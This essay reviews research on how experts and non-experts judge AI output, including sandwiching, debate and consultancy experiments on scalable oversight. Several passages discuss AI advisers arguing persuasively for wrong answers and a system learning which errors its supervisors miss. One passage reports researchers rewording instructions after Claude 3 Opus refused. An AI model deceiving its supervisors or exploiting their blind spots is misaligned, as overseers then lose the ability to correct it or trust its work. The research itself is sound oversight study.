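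Faulty reference answers also matter more as AI improves. Let a be the share of questions that a model really answers correctly, and ρ the share with a wrong reference answer. If the model never happens to match a wrong reference answer, then

share of apparent errors that are really correct = aρ / (1 − a + aρ)

Suppose 10% of the specialists' reference answers are wrong. For a weak model that answers 30% of the questions correctly, only about 4% of its apparent errors are really correct answers, and an examiner can safely ignore them. For a model that answers 95% correctly, about 66% of its apparent errors are questions it got right and the specialists got wrong.

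These mistakes affect a capability estimate in the same way as overly harsh marking. But neither harshness nor a wish to protect professional status can explain them, because the specialists wrote their answers before the models in these studies attempted the questions.

### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, proofs can sometimes be marked without any judgement by a rater. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every definition and step has an exact meaning. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by the permitted rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

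The proof checker applies the same rules whether a professor, a student or an AI wrote the proof, and fluent writing doesn't help a bad argument. Anyone can rerun it, including someone who couldn't follow the proof on paper. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, for which OpenAI released a formal proof. In some cases, the people prompting the agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

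People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. A program can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem, for instance if a definition leaves out the difficult case. But reading a statement and its definitions usually takes much less work than checking a long proof, and specialists can publicly debate whether the statement is right. Specialists also have to decide whether the theorem is interesting.

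A verified proof shows that AI proved a particular theorem. It doesn't show how often AI would succeed on similar problems, because people seldom hear about failed attempts. To estimate a success rate, researchers need to choose the problems in advance, as TheoPhysEval did.

### Fixing on the remaining flaws

Some engineers who use AI every day argue that specialists will underestimate it more as it improves. In their view, nobody minds a poor system's mistakes, but once the system is good, each remaining mistake stands out and annoys specialists, who talk about little else. They then overlook how much the system has improved and expect too little further improvement.

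This argument rests on experience, not measurement, and its last step, that specialists underestimate AI progress, only follows if they become harsher as AI gets better. Suppose three successive systems deserve scores of 5, 7 and 9. A specialist who always marks 2 points low gives them 3, 5 and 7, which underestimates every system but gets the rate of progress right. A specialist who marks them 1, 2 and then 3 points low gives them 4, 5 and 6, and so sees only half the true rate of progress.

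The research on pickier voters at Chatbot Arena gives some support to that assumption. But those voters are not specialists, and people who have seen better systems can raise their standards and still judge correctly how much better the new ones are.

Forecasts give mixed evidence. In 2022, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, Grace and colleagues found that the date had moved to 2047. This is what we would expect if the researchers had been underestimating progress, though they may also have overreacted to a year of striking releases. The programmers in METR's first trial, however, expected too much of AI, even though they saw plenty of flaws in its output and corrected them by hand.

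Specialists can also be right to focus on the last few flaws. If a system gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. A specialist who complains about the 5% of steps it gets wrong has identified why the system can't yet work alone. But if reliability rises to 99% per step, the system completes the task without a mistake 82% of the time, and someone who says only that it "still makes mistakes" has missed that its success rate more than doubled.

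Pass marks can hide progress in the same way. The research institute Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The judges know this work well, and their verdicts are good reasons not to hand it over entirely. But a model that improved from 40 to 85 against a pass mark of 90 would fail both times. In GDPval, most of the AI work that lost to a professional's was still usable.

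There is also no answer key for judging whether a test of AI is useful, or whether an AI has the "taste" in choosing problems that Chandra and colleagues think current agents lack. They say they can't quantify this and that other researchers may have had different experiences. Their view deserves weight because they know physics, but taste is easier to misjudge than a calculation with a known answer.

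Researchers could test the fixation argument directly by checking answers from several generations of AI against verified reference answers, then having specialists rate the same answers in random order without knowing which system wrote each one. The argument would be right if the specialists saw less improvement than the checks showed, and if that gap widened among the best systems.

### Assessing dangerous capabilities

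AI companies and governments also test whether AI could help someone do serious harm, such as by making a weapon or breaking into computer systems. Laypeople are poor judges of this. They may be alarmed by a page of technical vocabulary about a dangerous substance, even if it is useless because it repeats a textbook or leaves out the difficult step. They may also overlook a dull answer about equipment or storage that solves the one problem stopping someone.

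Suppose 5 of an AI system's 100 answers would really help an attacker. A layperson who flags whatever sounds frightening might flag 40 answers and catch 2 of the 5. A good specialist might flag 8 and catch 4. The layperson's flags make the system look far more dangerous than it is and still miss 3 of the 5 dangerous answers. Developers who act on those flags may block harmless questions from students and doctors while leaving most of the dangerous answers available.

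A specialist who is too quick to say that an AI's plan wouldn't work is judging the answer harshly but underestimating the risk. A plan with one wrong step in twenty may fail an exam, but a determined person might find and correct the mistake. Assessors should therefore ask specialists how much an answer would help a particular kind of person, beyond what that person could already find or work out, and how hard its errors would be to fix. The kind of person matters because a beginner and a trained chemist could get very different amounts of help from the same answer.

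Even good specialists can misjudge how capable AI is, as the programmers misjudged how much it was helping them. A randomised trial measures this more directly. Researchers give some people AI and others only ordinary sources, set them a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one, and count how many succeed. Specialists are still needed to choose a task similar enough to the dangerous one and to judge whether the finished work would function.

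Other people often can't check the specialists' conclusions, because publishing the evidence could be harmful or reveal trade secrets. In its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Assessors can make such conclusions easier to trust by publishing how well their specialists did on test cases with known answers, which reveals nothing about the dangerous material.

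## Whether non-experts can supervise AI that knows more than they do

If outsiders pass flawed work because they can't see the flaws, they may be unable to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They could approve mistakes or deliberate deception, and developers could then train new models on that approval. Researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that let weaker judges, either people or less capable AI models, supervise stronger AI systems. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using such methods in production, so the evidence comes from experiments.

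### How far outsiders fall short

GPQA, a 2023 test, shows how little a search engine helps people outside their own field. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and tried to make the answers hard to find online. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after a correction for mistakes they identified in retrospect. It reports a score of 34% for highly skilled people from other fields, who had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

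Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Assuming people guessed whenever they couldn't work out the answer, the outsiders worked out about 12% of the questions and the specialists about 53%.

GPQA tests whether people can answer a question, while a supervisor only has to judge someone else's answer. Judging may be easier when the answer comes with an explanation to check, but a persuasive explanation can also mislead a supervisor who would otherwise have stayed undecided.

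AI systems have now passed both groups. The best model scored 39% when the test came out, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that leading models exceeded the specialists' range within roughly a year. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists a score of 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Recent scores usually come from a subset of 198 questions, chosen partly because two specialists had answered them correctly, so these scores are not strictly comparable with the specialists' 65%. Even so, a current model probably answers questions like these better than the chemist supervising it.

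### The sandwiching test

Supervision of an AI system that outperforms everyone is hard to test, because nobody can reliably check the result. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which an AI system is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the AI without the experts' help, and the experts then check how well the non-experts did.

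In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) give the example of an experiment in which people with no clinical training, without consulting clinicians or medical literature, would try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. Clinicians would then judge the outcome. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to people who want software but can't fully specify it or check the result.

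If a method helps non-experts reach the experts' standard, experts might use it to supervise AI that is better than they are. This is an extrapolation, because a method that works for non-experts supervising a mediocre model could fail for experts supervising a brilliant one.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which participants chatted with an Anthropic language model and then answered multiple-choice questions. One group answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU test. The other answered questions about roughly 5,000-word short stories, with only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

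| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the AI did clearly better than either people or the AI alone, but they fell well short of the experts. Each group had only five members, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person did too well without help (84% and 89%) to count as a non-expert. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors of a more knowledgeable AI would not.

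The AI also raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so participants went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When the researchers combined the participants' answers into a weighted vote, the votes with the highest possible confidence, 99%, were right only 81% of the time.

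### How much the participants already knew

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and suggested a less encouraging explanation. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer on the rest. On the exam questions, they sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. The gap was larger in a second dataset from the same team, at 3.6 and 5.8 messages. If the gain had come mainly from cross-examining the AI, longer conversations might have ended in right answers more often.

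The message counts are only suggestive, because people naturally talk longer about harder questions. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could produce the whole gain. A score of 57.2% on four-option questions is what we would expect from people who know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they keep that 43% and accept the AI's answer on the other 57%, where it is right 57.2% of the time, they score

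0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76

The observed score was 75.4%. The calculation assumes that people recognise what they know and that the AI does equally well on the questions they know and the ones they don't. In practice, people and the AI probably find the same questions easy, which would lower the calculated score a little. On the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, but the observed score was 76.8%. Checking the AI's answers may have helped there, since participants could ask for a quotation and look for it in the text.

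This strategy improves the team's score, but it doesn't let the person supervise the AI on anything they don't know. It also helps less as models improve, because people know fewer things that the models don't.

### When accepting every answer works better

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that few participants knew: surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two options. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and its initial answers were right on exactly three-quarters of the questions.

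In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with an OpenAI model from 2023 and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. If they had accepted the AI's initial answer every time, they would have scored 75%.

The AI's initial answer was wrong on one question per participant, for a total of 192. Participants got 72 of these right, or 38%, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI had given the correct answer during the conversation. On the questions where its initial answer was right, the published figures imply that participants scored about 82%. If we treat a final answer that differs from the AI's initial answer as flagging an error, participants had a hit rate of 38% and a false-alarm rate of about 18%, for a d′ of 0.6. They were slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong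 ones, but they scored lower than they would have by accepting every initial answer.

This can happen because the AI gave many more right answers than wrong ones, so even a modest false-alarm rate did a lot of damage. If the AI is right a share *a* of the time, checking a two-option question beats accepting every answer only when

H × (1 − a) > F × a

The left side is the share of all questions on which the person corrects the AI, and the right side is the share on which the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one. At 75% accuracy, the hit rate must be more than three times the false-alarm rate, but here it was about twice. At 95% accuracy, it must be more than 19 times the false-alarm rate. The requirement is less strict if a flag only sends the answer to a specialist, because the specialist can keep a right answer that was flagged by mistake.

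Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both options before the conversation. They were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong, and not detectably less accurate when it was right. But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than the others' did, and the researchers had not planned to compare the groups on the AI's wrong answers, so that comparison needs repeating.

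The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Freelancers with the list scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 75%. The lists may have been too poor to help, since experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to be productive.

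After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat, but it more often raised their confidence than lowered it. The pattern was the same among the later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every question they got right.

Research can reassure people about an AI's answer without helping them judge it. In one question, participants had to choose which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 suggested checking that the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Because both sentences began with those words, confirming their meaning supported part of GPT-4's explanation but didn't help determine which translation was better. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants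 became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing an AI's answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group was small and wasn't randomly assigned, but its results raise the possibility that seeing the AI's answer first held back the participants who were best at research.

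*Confirmation Bias* (2026), the conference version of the paper, states that these results are little evidence of how promising scalable oversight is in general. The researchers tested two simple forms of help, and more elaborate ones might work.

### Debate and consultancy

Debate, probably the best-studied proposal, pits the adviser against an equally knowledgeable opponent who can expose its errors to the judge. It relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Once the opponent points out an error, a judge who could never have found it alone may recognise it.

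Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* with people playing all the roles, including 12 students from New York University's debate team. The questions were about short science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not.

1. The judge read a question with two possible answers and gave an initial probability for each.
2. Two debaters, one assigned to each answer, wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
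3. The judge commented or asked questions, and the debaters replied in turn. They could quote short passages, and the software marked genuine quotations.
4. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities and either continued or ended the debate.

In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to argue for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with AI models as the debaters and advisers.

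| Advisers and judges | Debate | Consultancy | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael: human advisers, human judges | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael: GPT-4 advisers, human judges | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan: AI advisers, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan: AI advisers, AI judges | 76% | 54% | 48% |

In experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate when they heard two human advisers debate than when they consulted only one. The human advisers were good at lying, and dishonest ones consulted alone fooled judges 40% of the time. A second debater added little when the adviser was GPT-4, which lied so badly that judges reached the right answer more often when it argued for the wrong one (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

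Accuracy also did not capture all of the harm from bad advice. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge continued. This score heavily penalizes confident errors. A judge who immediately called every question 50–50 would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 with human consultants. The judges with human consultants were right 74% of the time, but they would have scored higher by immediately answering 50–50 on every question.

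Khan and colleagues also made the AI advisers more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model predicted a judge would prefer. This made AI judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The debate result is encouraging because developers will probably build more persuasive systems anyway, and in debate the added persuasiveness seemed to help the judge.

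The judges in these experiments lacked a text rather than expertise, though, so any careful reader could understand the right passage once a debater quoted it. A layperson judging a debate about quantum chemistry may see the decisive equation and still not know who is right. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that researchers at DeepMind found no benefit from debate on tests such as GPQA and MMLU, where there was no hidden text to quote. The judges in the DeepMind research were weaker language models, so people might have done better.

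Consultancy is also an easy method to beat if real AI systems are usually honest. Judges who accept every consultant's claim are right 50% of the time by design, while those who accept every answer from a good AI system might be right 95% of the time. A debate that brings judges to 84% would then leave them less accurate than if they had simply accepted the system's answers. Michael and colleagues defend consultancy as a worst case, in which an AI has learned to argue well for both true and false claims. Debate could help judges supervise such a system even if it doesn't help with an honest one. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than with a modern AI that argued for its own preferred answer.

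Judges in the story experiments also had no stake in the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people who either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 judge factual claims about the disease. Both groups judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy. When people who accepted the consensus judged a claim wrongly both before and after the discussion, their confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate.

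### Non-programmers judging code

A team at New York University then tried to create a real gap in expertise by using judges with no programming experience. The judges saw a short computer program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce. In debates, one AI model argued for each output. In consultancies, a single model argued for an output the researchers had picked at random. Judges could also search the web.

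The team ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped that version of the project. On easy programs, the models (GPT-4 Turbo in the first pilot) could not argue convincingly for the wrong output, and judges could tell they were wrong even without an opposing debater. On harder programs, the models (Claude 3 Opus in the second pilot) made too many mistakes on both sides. Claude also refused to help when the instructions hinted at deception, so the researchers had to remove any mention of it.

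The AI couldn't mislead non-programmers, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate would protect them. Its result therefore isn't evidence that debate fails. Current models are far better at programming, so the same programs might now give a fairer test if researchers could get a model to argue sincerely for a wrong answer. The judges visited fewer than one website per session on average, so supervisors who are given a search engine may not use it.

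### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works on programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can check. One strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A copy of that model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model, rather than a person, judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

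The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. The judges' macro-F1, the measure that OpenAI used for HealthBench's AI grader, rose by 7 to 16 points. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected hardly any more correct ones. The judges had therefore become better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, not just stricter. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

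In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge used the critique to check the solution. Neither condition held in the other two pairs. Without a critic, one of those judges worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised what the critic had said. Because the two conditions held or failed together, and there were only five pairs, the study can't show whether each one matters separately.

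The updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and reports gains in five of eight pairings. It also casts some doubt on the second condition. Even in a successful pair, the judge did much worse when the critic was wrong, and the researchers suspect that judges were largely accepting a better critic's view without checking it. Critics may err mainly on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop. But if unchecked acceptance explains the gains, the judge has only moved its trust from the proposer to the critic, and someone still has to supervise the critic.

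A commenter on the update objected that the setup was not really debate, because the critic was free to agree, and that it resembled a grading program with an extra step. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial. They chose this design because forcing a model to attack a correct answer would make the comparison less fair. The experiment is therefore better evidence about getting a second opinion than about two AI systems arguing against each other.

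A layperson may accept a confident but wrong critique for the same reason they would have accepted the original answer. Before relying on a critic, an organisation could test whether the critic finds errors that its own raters miss, and whether those raters notice when the critic is wrong.

### Errors that experts have marked

Most of these experiments record only whether the judge reached the right verdict, so a judge who rejects a wrong proof because of a harmless spelling mistake still gets full credit. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers check whether a judge found the real error. It contains five sets of long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts confirmed which answers were correct and identified specific errors in the others.

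With the errors marked, researchers can check whether a judge objected to the real flaw or to something irrelevant. They can also examine the AI debaters. If judges do worse on harder questions, the arguments may have become difficult to follow, or both debaters may have started to use false claims, so that the honest side loses its advantage. Verdicts alone can't distinguish these two problems, and the second is more serious because training on such debates could teach models to argue dishonestly.

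Expert-marked errors would also help research on critiques. In an experiment cited by Recchia and colleagues, AI-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. AI critics sometimes invent problems, so researchers could compare the reported flaws with the experts' marks to see how many were real.

The difficulty of the material already limits its use for sandwiching, which requires experts to outperform the AI. In early 2025, experts outperformed the best models on only some of the tasks, and that number has probably fallen since. Harder questions would not fully solve the problem, because experts can mark only the errors they can find. The faulty reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam show how often specialists get very hard questions wrong.

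### From lenient outsiders to failed supervision

One argument that supervision by outsiders will fail is that they approve flawed AI work and that help doesn't change this. Good evidence supports the first claim in some settings. Laypeople in the GPT-3 study called 87% of low-accuracy medical answers valid. But this leniency depends on what outsiders expect by default, so it won't appear everywhere.

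The claim about help is less certain. Help may restore supervisors' ability to tell good output from bad, or it may only make them more confident in the verdicts they would have given anyway. It may also change their default expectation, so that they accept or reject more output regardless of its quality.

In the table's hypothetical example, an AI system gets 80 of 100 answers right. The unaided supervisor is the outsider from the earlier examples, who flags 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Figures are rounded.

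| Effect of the help | Wrong answers caught (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 6 | 8 | 78 |
| Restores discernment | 14 | 4 | 90 |
| Only raises confidence | 6 | 8 | 78 |
| Makes the supervisor more trusting | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Makes the supervisor more suspicious | 11 | 22 | 70 |
| Supervisor accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Help that makes the supervisor more trusting raises the number of correct verdicts from 78 to 80, but the supervisor now catches only two wrong answers instead of six. Overall accuracy alone would make this look like a success, so researchers need to report accuracy on the AI's wrong answers separately. They also need to report accuracy on its right answers, because a more suspicious supervisor catches 11 wrong answers but rejects 22 right ones.

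A supervisor's accuracy also needs to be compared with the accuracy of simply accepting every answer. The more trusting supervisor scores the same as someone who accepts everything, so the checking has added almost nothing to overall accuracy. Supervisors' confidence has to be measured separately because their verdicts don't show it, and a supervisor who feels sure is less likely to ask a specialist.

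By these measures, experiments on helping judges have had mixed results. Critics helped some AI judges tell right answers from wrong ones. Reading arguments for both sides may have helped people judge wrong answers, while online research mostly raised their confidence. The human debates worked better than consultancy, but nobody has compared them with accepting the answers of an AI that is usually right. Repeated errors might eventually make people less inclined to assume an AI is right, though the experiments on trust suggest that this happens mainly when someone tells them the correct answers.

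Even if outsiders still miss many errors after getting help, their supervision can be good enough for some purposes. Catching 14 of 20 wrong answers would be useful for quality control, where errors are accidental and specialists can check a sample. The same catch rate would offer much less protection against a system that has learned which errors its supervisors miss, because it could make only those. Tests that include only accidental errors can't measure this risk, which is why debate researchers want to include advisers that argue skilfully for wrong answers.

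Many important tasks also don't come with two options to choose between. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses research on whether an AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims. A supervisor could divide this research into smaller questions, but one of them might be how much an experiment on a different model reveals about the system. Experts may disagree about that, and no reference answer exists. Dividing the work still helps if people can judge the parts more accurately than the whole, and researchers can test this on past projects with known outcomes.
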